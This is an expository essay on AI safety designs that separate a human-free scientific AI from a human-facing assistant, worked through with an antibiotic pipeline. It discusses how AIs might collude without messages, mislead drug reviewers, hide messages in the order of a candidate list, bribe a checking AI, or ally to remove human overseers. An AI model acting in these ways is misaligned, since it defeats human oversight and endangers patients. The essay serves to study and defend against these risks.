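# Keeping scientific AI and human-facing assistants in separate systems

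## What is being separated, and why

One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to divide its work between two systems. A scientific system works on science and engineering and learns as little as possible about people. A general assistant talks to people and works to get results into use. Suppose, for example, that the scientific system proposes a new antibiotic, a molecule that kills a resistant bacterium. Someone must then run clinical trials, file for approval with a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arrange manufacture, and persuade hospitals to stock and prescribe the drug.

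The scientific stage already exists on a small scale. In August 2025 James Collins, a synthetic biologist at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, and his colleagues published two compounds that generative AI models had designed. Both kill drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and one, DN1, also kills MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. To find the other, NG1, the team started with about 45 million chemical fragments, according to Technology Networks' *AI-Designed Antibiotics Show Promise Against Drug-Resistant Bacteria*. Machine-learning models cut these to 4 million with predicted activity, and filters for toxicity, instability and redundancy left about a million. Two generative models then built about 7 million candidates from one promising fragment. The team shortlisted 1,000, picked 80 for possible synthesis, and ended up with two synthesized compounds, one of which, NG1, worked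 in cell cultures and in mice. The models were trained on a library of about 40,000 chemicals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*. Such a library contains almost nothing about how doctors or regulators think.

The work after design is slower and involves far more people. Collins told Fierce Biotech that the real limit was whether chemists could make the molecules, not computing time. Phare Bio, a nonprofit he co-founded, took on moving both compounds toward the clinic. According to eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough*, the compounds were "still years from patient use".

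A later case reached a patient sooner. In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient with a drug-resistant *E. coli* infection had received bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) designed by its genome model. The FDA had authorised the treatment as compassionate use, a pathway for seriously ill patients who have run out of approved options. Nobody outside the company knows whether it worked, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026). The company also claims that AI can cut the computational design stage to days, whereas finding a suitable natural phage can take weeks or months. Synthesis, laboratory validation, production and safety testing still take time, as IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* points out. If antibiotics follow the same pattern, trials, filings, manufacturing and persuasion will make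 up a growing share of the total effort as the science gets faster, and developers will have more reason to hand that work to an AI too.

### The scientific system, the assistant and the human model

A scientific system is an AI that developers train and use only for science, engineering or mathematics, and keep away from data about people as far as possible. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called this idea STEM AI. In his version, developers train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it models nothing outside that domain. The aim is to keep the model from modelling humans, because without a detailed picture of human behaviour it would be much less able to trick the people who run it.

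Hubinger did not think the restriction was enough by itself. A model that considers only technical problems could still create other models that consider things outside the sandbox. He also thought the best possible STEM AIs, in the theoretical limit of training, would likely have goals at odds with human ones. So the restriction mostly removes a way for the system to get bad goals past human reviewers, rather than giving it good ones.

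A human model is a system's internal knowledge of how people think, judge and react. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a short look. A human model in their sense captures those procedures. In the antibiotic example, people want a drug that cures patients without harming them, but they judge it by its dossier. A good dossier usually means a good drug, but problems arise when a bad drug has a good dossier.

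No scientific system will be completely free of human modelling. Collins's team asked for molecules that were non-toxic and drug-like, which reveals that they are meant for patients. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them, and suspect that puzzles reveal more when people have tuned them to encode a practical human problem. The definition therefore has to include "as far as possible".

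An assistant is a general AI that talks to people and works to get a result adopted. It needs a model of humans to do this. To recruit volunteers for the antibiotic trial, it has to predict which worries keep people from signing up. To draft the filing, it has to anticipate a reviewer's questions. To persuade a hospital, it needs some idea of how the hospital's pharmacy committee reacts to a high price or a competitor's data.

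If the assistant is used to work on the scientific system's molecule, the pipeline, meaning the whole chain from a scientific question to a result in use, again contains both the chemistry and the knowledge of people. Suppose the molecule damages the kidneys, but only after two years, and the trial lasts one. The scientific system cannot make that risk look small to a reviewer, but an assistant that its developers reward for adoption may be able to. It could do so without any information about the kidneys if training has taught it that presentations discussing long-term uncertainty don't get approved. The two-system design has to address whether the safety gain from restricting the scientific system survives this arrangement.

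Knowledge of people can also enter at the start of the pipeline. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that it is not obvious how to use a system without a human model well, because somebody must first turn a vague human wish into a well-specified technical task. In the approach they describe, only humans or systems that do not model humans may do this. For example, hospitals might prefer a pill to a drip, but somebody has to restate that preference as a requirement about absorption and chemical stability before the scientific system can act on it. If the assistant writes the requirement, its model of people influences the chemistry, and restricting the scientific system's training data does not prevent this.

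### Separation of duties

Accountants have long used separation of duties for sensitive tasks that are too useful to give up. Under this rule, no single party can complete such a task alone. Banks apply it as the maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, which requires one employee to enter a transaction and a different employee to confirm it before it goes through.

A clerk who both approves invoices and releases payments can invent a supplier, approve its bill and send the money to an account she controls. If a colleague releases the payments, the clerk has to get the fake bill past somebody who gains nothing from the theft.

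The Association of Corporate Treasurers says that no employee should be in a position both to commit and to conceal a fraud or an error in the usual course of work. Concealing a small loss allows it to become a large one. According to the internal-control principles for banks published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors who review major losses from poor controls typically find inadequate segregation of duties among the main causes. The example given is one person responsible for both the front office of a trading operation, which makes the deals, and the back office, which records them. That person can lose money and then alter the figures to hide the loss.

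The same principles list a less obvious conflict, between assessing a borrower's loan documents and monitoring the borrower after the loan. A similar conflict arises with the antibiotic, because whoever built the case for approval has a motive to overlook side effects that appear later. Some regulators make the practice compulsory. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires banks to have cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

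Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. In the paper, the key holders can be individuals, organisations or programs, so an AI system could plausibly be one of them.

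Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, distinguished controlling the disclosure of data from protecting its integrity. Most discussion of computer security at the time was about disclosure, the military's concern with classified information. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses are mainly concerned with the integrity of their data, and they based an integrity policy on commercial data-processing practice. The antibiotic pipeline has both problems, but integrity looks like the bigger one, because a competitor who reads the molecule's structure does commercial damage, while a slanted claim about its safety injures patients if it travels from the laboratory to the ward uncorrected.

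A current official version is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under AC-5, an organisation identifies the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. For instance, the staff who administer access controls do not also administer the audits. NIST notes that violations can span several systems, and that organisations should therefore consider all their systems together when they set the policy. An inspector who certified the scientific system and the assistant separately, without checking what passes between them, would miss such violations.

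According to the discussion of AC-5, separation reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which is an important qualification. If the clerk and her colleague agree to split the money, they can still pay the invented supplier. The rule therefore depends on parties who have different interests and cannot easily conspire. Employees usually meet both conditions without special effort by the employer. They have separate bank accounts and careers, and proposing a fraud is dangerous because the other person may report it. Two AI systems have no careers to lose. If one company trained both on much the same data, they may also share blind spots and let the same error through without conspiring. The designers therefore have to build in the differences that two employees would usually already have.

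The two-system design also differs from a bank's because the assistant does not examine the scientific system's work the way a checker examines a maker's. It takes the molecule and carries on to the next job. Dividing the work limits what each system can do alone, but it does not provide a check, so the design needs people to do the checking.

### The four separations

The two-system design separates the scientific system from the assistant in four respects:

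- Memory: neither system can read what the other has stored, and the two share no files, logs or databases.
- Goals: developers train each system to do well at its own part of the job, and neither earns any reward for the other's success.
- Developer: different organisations build, train and update the two systems.
- Human handoff: people examine one system's output and decide what, if anything, the other system receives.

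For the antibiotic, this means the assistant never queries the scientific system. A team of chemists and physicians receives the proposed structure with its predicted activity and toxicity, orders the laboratory tests, and passes on to the assistant only what it needs for the trial and the filing. Information going back to the scientific system also passes through the team. If the trial shows kidney damage, the team sends back a description of the damage as a chemistry problem, without the assistant's notes on how the trial doctors reacted to the news.

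Several of these rules resemble principles in the older security literature. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that several users share, because each one is a potential path for information between them. Separate memory follows the same reasoning. Their principle of least privilege, under which every program gets only the access its job requires, supports keeping data about people out of the scientific system. Their glossary also includes something similar to the handoff, called a "prescript". This is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and it creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. NIST also provides for human review of information flows where a fully automated decision is not possible. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves careful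 review but may still be acceptable.

The full design combines several authors' proposals. Hubinger's covers only the scientific system. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about human models, and the rule for dividing the work comes from accounting and computer security. An objection to the full design is therefore not necessarily an objection to any one of its parts.

There are four main positions on whether to build a two-system design. Supporters hold that separate systems with people in between prevent any one AI from having both technical power and knowledge of people. Sceptics reply that the parts still act as one system, because the pipeline as a whole selects for results that get past people, wherever the boundary is. Advocates of monitoring would keep the systems separate, but also record and review what the assistant does and be able to stop it. Advocates of integration prefer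 one system that understands both the molecule and the patients, partly because a science-only AI can do much less, and would focus their safety work on making that system trustworthy.

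## The case for two separate systems with people in between

The case for two systems starts from the problem that people want to know whether an AI's design is good but can only judge how it looks to them. In February 2019 Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that looking good is better evidence of being good when the AI has no human model. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* presented their post as a call for the field to start prioritising approaches that work without human models. Their argument is the main reason for keeping human models out of the scientific system, though they did not propose a pair of systems.

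### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a new city that wants an advanced general AI to design its mass transit system. Its engineers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about a made-up city. Then they try stranger made-up cities to see whether it still performs well when the inputs change. The designs look sensible and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The engineers must now decide whether to feed in the real city's data and build the result.

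That depends on how the AI came to produce designs that people like. Without a human model, it could hardly do so except by designing transit systems that work. With a human model, it could also do so by making its proposals more convincing, and the sandbox tests can't distinguish the two because they rely on the engineers' own judgement. If the engineers had an independent measure of what the city's residents want, they could check the designs against that instead. The engineers would also prefer not to be fooled, and an AI that had learned and respected this preference would be fine. But then the audit relies on the developers having got that preference right, which is one of the things it was supposed to check.

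The argument has a simple probabilistic form. Reviewers want to know the chance that a design is good, given that it looks good:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good)

An AI's model of humans mainly raises the chance that a bad design looks good, which makes passing review weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs that pass are good. If the AI has learned to get 60% of its bad designs past the reviewers, only 60% of the designs that pass are good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

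How far it drops in practice depends on whether a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, which probably varies a lot by field. It is hard to fake a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish, but much easier to make a drug look safe if the harm only appears after the trial has ended.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to studying for exams. If a student studies the material, her test score is a fairly good measure of what she knows, but if she studies past tests, it measures how good she is at passing tests. Knowledge and skill at passing tests usually go together, but the connection weakens as scores rise. In this comparison, a human model corresponds to the past tests and the audit to the exam. The worry therefore grows with capability, because the more impressive a proposal looks, the harder it is to infer its quality from its appearance.

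Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an audit is never fully independent. When engineers reject a flawed design, fix the system and try again, they gradually select for versions whose flaws they don't notice. This bias is called outer-loop selection, and it occurs even if the AI has no human model. They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that uses a human model, because that pressure applies far more often. A review team might reject a few dozen designs in a year, while a training run can adjust a model millions of times.

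People should judge the antibiotic before the assistant writes anything about it, because the molecule's record is good evidence only as long as no system that models humans has shaped it. A persuasive filing from the assistant is weak evidence about the drug, so whoever reviews the filing needs the original record to compare it with.

Kumar and Garrabrant also advise developers to decide early whether to use human models. Those who want one should build it with great care, and those who think it a mistake should leave it out entirely. The two-system design uses a human model in the assistant but not in the scientific AI, so developers still have to make a human model safe.

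### Bugs

Leaving out the human model should also limit the damage from bugs. Even developers who have a correct theory of safe AI may implement it badly and build a slightly different system. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system close to the intended design to be safe too. A bug changes how a system's knowledge affects its behaviour, so a buggy system that knows little about people has less knowledge it could use against them.

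Their toy example is a reversed sign, which makes a system minimise what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving system would then fail at puzzles, but a system built around human preferences would pursue whatever people most want to avoid. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. OpenAI had told its human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that, in natural-sounding language. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The model found this target because the ratings contained information about what people disliked.

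Two other dangers also depend on a system's knowledge of people. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses those models to manipulate them, so a fairly small error could turn the first into the second. And if a system accurately represents human values and tries to satisfy them, outsiders can threaten those values to influence it.

The argument is weaker for drug design than for puzzles. A scientific system needs some measure of toxicity to avoid designing toxic drugs, and if the sign of that measure were reversed, the system would design poisons. It would have little information about how to get anyone to take them, though, and an ordinary test on human cells would probably expose the mistake. Separation offers less protection against the assistant, which still has a model of humans and all the associated risks. It only keeps the assistant from having the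 chemistry as well.

### What makes collusion hard

Both systems could still turn out to have bad goals. The scientific system might hide a flaw in the molecule while the assistant steers reviewers away from it. This would be collusion, in which two or more systems work together against the people who run them, with or without exchanging messages. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to avoid.

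Drexler was writing about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Some safety researchers had argued that if people can't trust any single oracle, they gain nothing by asking one to check another, because the oracles will collude. Drexler asked what would have to be true for that to happen, and listed five conditions that help collusion, each with an opposite that hinders it. When he reissued the list with comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he added a sixth pair, on communication. The table shows the 2025 list and the part of the two-system design that affects each pair.

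| Pair | Helps collusion (A) | Hinders collusion (B) | Separation that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few actors | Many actors | None, though the handoff adds people |
| 2 | The plot works even if some refuse | The plot fails unless all take part | Human handoff |
| 3 | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Developer; goals in part |
| 4 | Any pair can communicate freely | Information flows through a few limited channels | Memory and human handoff |
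| 5 | Repeated decisions, observable actions | Single decisions, little to observe | Memory |
| 6 | Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Actors lack shared knowledge of the circumstances | Memory and developer |

The number of systems matters because with more of them, more would have to go along with a plot. The basic design has two, the smallest number possible, and none of the four separations adds more. Drexler's own designs use many more systems, some competing to propose answers and others criticising those answers. The developer of a scientific system could borrow this approach by having three differently trained versions work on the same specification, but the basic two-system design doesn't require it.

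The second pair concerns refusals. If a plot needs every member, a single critic who speaks up can end it, which is why Drexler would employ diverse critics. In the antibiotic pipeline, neither system examines the other's work, so neither has much chance to expose the other. The reviewers' refusal is the one that matters, because nothing moves without their release. The handoff therefore makes collusion sensitive to defectors, but only if the reviewers notice that something is wrong.

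Actors with the same history and aims can predict each other and are likely to want the same outcome. Separate developers give the two systems different histories, though how different is an empirical question. Separate goals only partly meet Drexler's condition, which includes adversarial objectives, such as rewarding one system for finding faults in another's answers. The scientific system's goal is a potent molecule and the assistant's is a finished filing. These goals differ but aren't opposed, and overlooking a flaw could serve both.

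The two-system design has its greatest effect on communication between the systems. Separate memory means they share no files, so the only channel left is the handoff, which goes through people.

Repeated decisions help collusion because each actor can see whether the other kept the bargain last time and respond. Separate memory hides most of this history. To make each decision a one-off, developers also have to apply a fixed model to each problem with no record of earlier ones. Drexler thinks they would do this anyway because it gives stable results. He makes similar points about most of his conditions, arguing that people who build reliable systems already want competing proposals, independent critics and few unnecessary connections between components.

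Finally, AI systems are less able to exploit conditions that favour collusion if they don't know about them. A general assistant's training text probably included descriptions of two-system designs, but a scientific system trained on chemistry would have seen none if its data filters worked. In that case, the two lack common knowledge of their situation.

Collusion without messages is the hardest case. Drexler considers systems so capable that they infer each other's existence from minimal information and independently settle on the same plot. He replies that such systems would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors, and would recognise that deception was risky. This reply seems much stronger for the many competing systems he has in mind than for one scientific system and one assistant, where only people could expose the plot. Critics add that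 the pipeline as a whole can go wrong even if its parts never collude.

### Proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler also proposes organising large tasks into four roles. Generative models compete to propose plans and to criticise them. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents then execute the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. Drexler bases this on how human organisations already handle big projects.

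In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler gives drug development as an example of a task that suits this model well, because it requires coordinating many skills and technologies over time. He thinks that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler. In the antibiotic pipeline, the scientific system proposes the molecule, people at the handoff choose, and the assistant carries out their decision. But the basic design gives nobody the job of overseeing the assistant once it has its instructions, and advocates of monitoring want to fill that gap.

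Drexler notes in the same essay that dividing labour into roles does not imply dividing competence, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. In his 2019 report, he gives the example of a machine translator, which benefits from knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives but still only translates. He also recommends models of human approval as a safety tool. So Kumar and Garrabrant would restrict what a system knows, while Drexler would mostly restrict its task and its connections. The two-system design does both, but someone persuaded only by Drexler has little reason to keep the scientific system ignorant of people.

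He is more helpful on what separate goals should mean. Suppose that developers reward an AI adviser for the results of its advice. Its expected reward is then roughly

P(client follows the advice) × value if the client follows it

and the adviser can raise this through persuasion as well as through better advice. If the developers reward only the second factor, the value given that the client follows the advice, then persuasion earns nothing. Applied to the antibiotic, this means scoring a molecule on how well it would work if doctors used it, whether or not the reviewers release it.

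The assistant can't have quite the same protection, because its job is to win adoption. Its developers could still reward it for complete and accurate filings instead of for approvals. Drexler expects competition to work against this, since the most popular advisory systems may be those that optimise their advice for appeal.

### The antibiotic, step by step

Together, these ideas suggest a six-step procedure for the antibiotic. Each step closes a channel and loses some information that an integrated system would have kept.

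A team of chemists and physicians first writes a specification. They might specify a molecule that kills the bacterium below a certain concentration, spares human cells at a hundred times that concentration, survives stomach acid and takes at most ten steps to synthesise. They leave out context such as what hospitals will pay, what the regulator has rejected before and who will review the result, so the scientific system can't learn the reviewers' habits from the task. The assistant takes no part in the writing, in keeping with Kumar and Garrabrant's rule about who may write specifications. Drexler is less strict. In his sketch of an AI design service, one layer of software turns conversation into informal concepts and another turns those into technical specifications.

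The scientific system receives requirements without the reasons behind them. If the team asks for a pill because hospitals are short of nurses to run drips, the system can't suggest a long-acting injection that would solve the same problem. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about.

The scientific system then returns its candidates in a fixed format. For each molecule, it gives a structure, predicted activity and toxicity, a confidence figure for each prediction and a route for synthesis. The format has no free text, so the system can't argue for a candidate or play down a weakness, as it could with supporting arguments like those in the transit example.

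A fixed format also reduces the room for a hidden message to the assistant but doesn't eliminate it. Collins's team picked 80 molecules for possible synthesis, and the order of a list of 80 can encode about 395 bits, or roughly 50 characters of text. The team can remove any message in the order by sorting the list by molecular weight, though the choice of molecules could still encode one. A drawback of the format is that it leaves out explanations. If the system's calculations show that a molecule resembles a family of drugs with late kidney effects, and the form has no field for this, the chemists won't find out.

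Next, a laboratory that works for neither developer makes the molecule and tests it on bacteria, human cells and animals, so the scientific system's predictions can't serve as evidence for its own work. The tests also provide a measure that doesn't depend on human approval, which the engineers in the transit example lacked, because bacteria die or survive regardless of how a proposal is written. But this measure is limited to what the laboratory tests, which provide a lot of evidence about potency and very little about what happens to kidneys after two years.

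Whether the laboratory should see the scientific system's predictions is a judgement call. If it doesn't, its staff can't be swayed by them, but they also won't know where the system was least certain, so they can't concentrate their tests there.

After the tests, people decide whether to release the molecule. They see the specification, the fixed-format record and the laboratory's results, but nothing from the assistant. At least two people from different organisations should have to agree. This step closes the direct path between the two systems and keeps the assistant from arguing for a molecule before the decision. Following Drexler, the reviewers could also consult AI critics used only to find problems.

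The reviewers don't have the assistant's practical knowledge. The assistant might have predicted that few patients would keep taking a drug that requires six doses a day. The reviewers should keep a record of every rejected candidate, because a pass by the fortieth version after 39 failures is much more likely to be the result of outer-loop selection than a pass by the first version. How often reviewers catch flaws in practice is a separate empirical question.

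If the team releases the molecule, it writes an approved summary for the assistant in its own words. The summary covers what the drug does, the proposed doses, the known risks and the open questions. The regulator will also need the structure and the raw data, but people can attach those to the filing without passing them through the assistant. The assistant therefore never receives the scientific system's output, and rewriting removes most messages hidden in the wording or order of that output. The regulator can also check the assistant's account against data the assistant never handled.

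The drawback is that the assistant writes about chemistry it doesn't understand. It may cut a caveat because it can't tell why the caveat matters, and it can't answer an unexpected technical question during a meeting with the regulator.

Such questions reach the scientific system only through people. If trial doctors report raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the assistant passes the report to the team, which decides whether the scientific system needs to know and, if so, restates it as a chemistry problem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler lists tools that would let rival states share some information while protecting the rest. Several would be useful here: automated redaction, query filtering and rate limits on requests.

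This keeps human reactions from reaching the scientific system. It also removes emphasis, so the system can't tell a fatal objection from a routine query, and every exchange has to wait for a person. A little information still gets through, because a long series of kidney questions reveals what reviewers worry about. Starting the system afresh for each question keeps it from connecting them, as long as nobody later trains it on the accumulated questions.

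### A weaker translator

One variant, from the January 2024 post *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, lets the scientific system explain itself freely but puts a restricted AI between it and people. Developers would train a "scientist AI" on a large scientific corpus translated entirely into Sumerian, a language extinct for about 4,000 years, and keep it in a secure environment. A second, less capable model, the reporter, would translate its output into English, but only if the content is about medical research. Human operators could communicate with the scientist AI only through the reporter.

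To manipulate the operators, the scientist AI would first have to trick the reporter. If it escaped, it would find it harder to manipulate people online, and it would leave traces, because Sumerian rarely appears on the internet outside ancient text studies. The post estimates that fewer than a thousand experts are fluent in the language. It presents the scheme as an application of least privilege. According to the comments, the idea came from a brainstorming session about internship projects. The post explicitly declines to vouch for this exact design, and its research on Sumerian took about two hours.

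In the antibiotic pipeline, the reporter would replace the fixed format, so the chemists would again get explanations, including the remark about late kidney effects that had no field on the form. In Drexler's terms, the reporter would also add a third actor that any plotters would have to win over or fool. A less capable reporter is less likely to have dangerous plans of its own, but a much more capable scientific system may easily trick it.

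Commenters on *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* objected that translation loses meaning and makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, when reading that reasoning is one of the better ways to notice that something is wrong. One commenter preferred Welsh, which they thought would give most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks. Another pointed out that a model that becomes superhuman at physics or at breaking into computers is dangerous whether or not it can read any human language.

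The objection most relevant to the antibiotic is that genuine medical instructions could have side effects that serve a hidden goal. A reporter that filters by topic would let these instructions through because they are about medicine. A fixed format might also let them through if the side effects came from the molecule itself, and the laboratory and the reviewers would then have to catch the problem.

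## The objection that the parts still act as one system

Some critics think that separating the scientific system from the assistant leaves most of the danger in place. The two systems may cooperate even if they can't communicate, or the pipeline may produce something harmful without any cooperation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the argument about cooperation in an online debate with Drexler in late 2022, after Drexler republished his case that people can prevent collusion among AI systems.

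### Cooperation without messages

Yudkowsky described twenty entities, all much smarter than people, that would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it hubris to expect betrayal just because one had arranged the incentives for it. The entities wouldn't need to exchange messages. Each could model the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

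How high it has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a plot brings a system a gain G if its partner joins in, and a loss L if the partner refuses and people find out. If the system puts the chance that its partner joins in at q, the plot is worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × L, which means q > L / (G + L)

If the loss from discovery is nine times the gain from success, q must exceed 90%. Separate memory, goals and developers all lower q, because each system knows less about the other. In these terms, Yudkowsky expects q to rise again as systems get better at reasoning about each other.

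*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains why separate systems might still act as one. Some actions serve a goal better than others, so systems that reason well will tend to reason alike, and each can predict the other by examining its own thinking. The essay compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like the liar. People would be in the third suspect's position because they can't predict the AIs well enough to coordinate with them. Yudkowsky added that anyone who could predict AIs that well wouldn't need several, because they could build one that they knew would cooperate.

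He has also described how an AI that designs tiny machines might bribe the AI that checks its designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half of its gains with any checker that approves the design, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new AI in the design, and only a superhuman checker would notice that this AI will divide the gains between the designer and the checker. Neither version fits the antibiotic pipeline well. The assistant receives a summary in the reviewers' own words, so an offer hidden in the design wouldn't reach it, and it can't see the scientific system's workings to verify a promise.

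The essay also gives a more ordinary explanation. Two colonial powers that hate each other may still make a deal at a local tribe's expense, because they negotiate with each other all the time and see the tribe's envoy only occasionally. A commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other and that tribes did pick sides, and was asked in reply how often the tribes ended up better off. In any case, this explanation depends on who talks to whom, and the two-system design gives people the regular contact that the envoy lacked, since both systems deal with people constantly and never with each other. If the handoff works, the only version of the objection left is that the systems could act as one without exchanging messages.

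### Whether the systems have aims of their own

Drexler answered that Yudkowsky's argument didn't apply to his proposal. In his view, the word "superintelligences" makes intelligence sound like a thing, when it is a property, like skill at prediction. A system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without being a mind with plans for the world. He pointed to large language models, which developers train to predict text. Such a model can simulate characters who want things, but training it to predict does not reward it for making anything happen.

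Drexler also thought the burden of proof was on his critics. He claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so a counterargument would have to cover nearly every arrangement, and he asked for something like a theorem. Yudkowsky said there would be no formal proof, since some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely betray each other. He cared about the sets that developers can actually reach with current training methods. Another commenter found Drexler's standard unhelpful, because people have to choose between approaches by how likely they are to work. This seems right for the antibiotic example. A developer needs to know whether this scientific system and this assistant would collude, and learns little from hearing that some other pair wouldn't.

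Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might well fail to cooperate with each other. He then asked what anyone could do with them that would stop somebody else from destroying the world with stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and adversarial testing, and building up physical defences before the stronger systems arrive. But somebody who only wants a new antibiotic doesn't have to answer Yudkowsky's question, and can rely on his concession as long as the systems stay weak enough.

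A scientific system that reads a specification, returns a list of molecules and then starts afresh closely resembles the systems Drexler has in mind. An assistant that spends two years steering a drug through trials and approval is more like Yudkowsky's, because it pursues a distant result through many steps. Collusion by prediction requires two parties with aims, so it may be enough to keep the scientific system free of aims. This could be difficult. Hubinger expects the best possible systems of this kind to have goals that conflict with human ones, and developers will probably want a scientific system that can plan a long research programme by itself.

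### Whether one system's gain is the other's loss

Even if both systems have long-range aims, they might work against each other. One commenter argued that two agents with unrelated goals are in a zero-sum game, because each aims to remake the universe in its own way and only one can succeed. An alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to turn on the other, and either might ally with people instead.

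Yudkowsky thought that an AI would have a reason to betray its partner only if their goals were exact opposites. Another participant, TekhneMakre, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, supported this with a set of payoffs:

| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it, for example because people switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

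In a constant-sum game, which is a zero-sum game up to a change of scale, every row would have the same total. Here the last row has a lower total than the others. Both systems would prefer to get rid of people and toss a coin for the universe, because the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each and a shutdown is worth nothing. If their goals were exact opposites, each would value the other's victory at −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a shutdown, so neither would gain from getting rid of people.

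The first commenter replied that somebody always wins in the long run, so the last row hardly ever happens, and that people are just a third player either AI could team up with. The second claim assumes that people are as good a partner as another AI, but Yudkowsky's point about prediction was that they aren't.

Developers could try to give the two systems opposite goals, for example by rewarding the assistant for every flaw it finds in the molecule and deducting the same amount from the scientific system's reward. The commenter thought it easy to invert a goal this way, while Yudkowsky thought it would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training provides. They disagree about what the systems would care about. If the systems care only about their scores, opposed scores make them opponents. If they have picked up aims beyond the task, the scores matter little to them and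 both still want to avoid the outcome in the last row.

### Only two systems

The design has only two systems, so it meets the first of Drexler's conditions that help collusion. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, considers this a serious problem. His post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed dividing an advanced AI's work into learning a model of the world, planning with that model and acting, with people reviewing the model and the plans. He said in the post that he would fill its comment section with his own questions and answers. One of these is about collusion, so he almost certainly wrote the answer.

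In it, he accepts Drexler's argument that people can make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles of systems. For an unconstrained two-player game, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems approach superintelligence. He has since replaced the plan with a research programme called Safeguarded AI and described the post as largely outdated, but he did not withdraw his judgement about collusion when he said so.

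His example of a two-player game is AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Debaters hear each other's arguments, which gives them a channel that the two systems in the antibiotic pipeline lack. But debaters also have opposed goals, and the two systems don't. It's not clear which difference matters more, so his word "unconstrained" is only a limited reason for hope.

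A plot could be less likely to go ahead if it needs more partners. If it needs one partner, who has a 95% probability of joining, it has a 95% chance. If it needs nineteen partners who decide independently, each with the same probability, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. But if all nineteen think alike, they will all join or all refuse, so the chance stays at 95%.

The objection is strongest when the parts are copies of one model. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* cites the fact that all copies of ChatGPT are identical as evidence that AI has turned out more like Yudkowsky's picture than Drexler's. A company could use a single model for all the roles in Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, and dividing the roles would not by itself create a second actor. Drexler advises treating several copies as one source of information. He also suggests denying them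 a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to time their actions together, and restarting saved copies with varied inputs to probe for deception.

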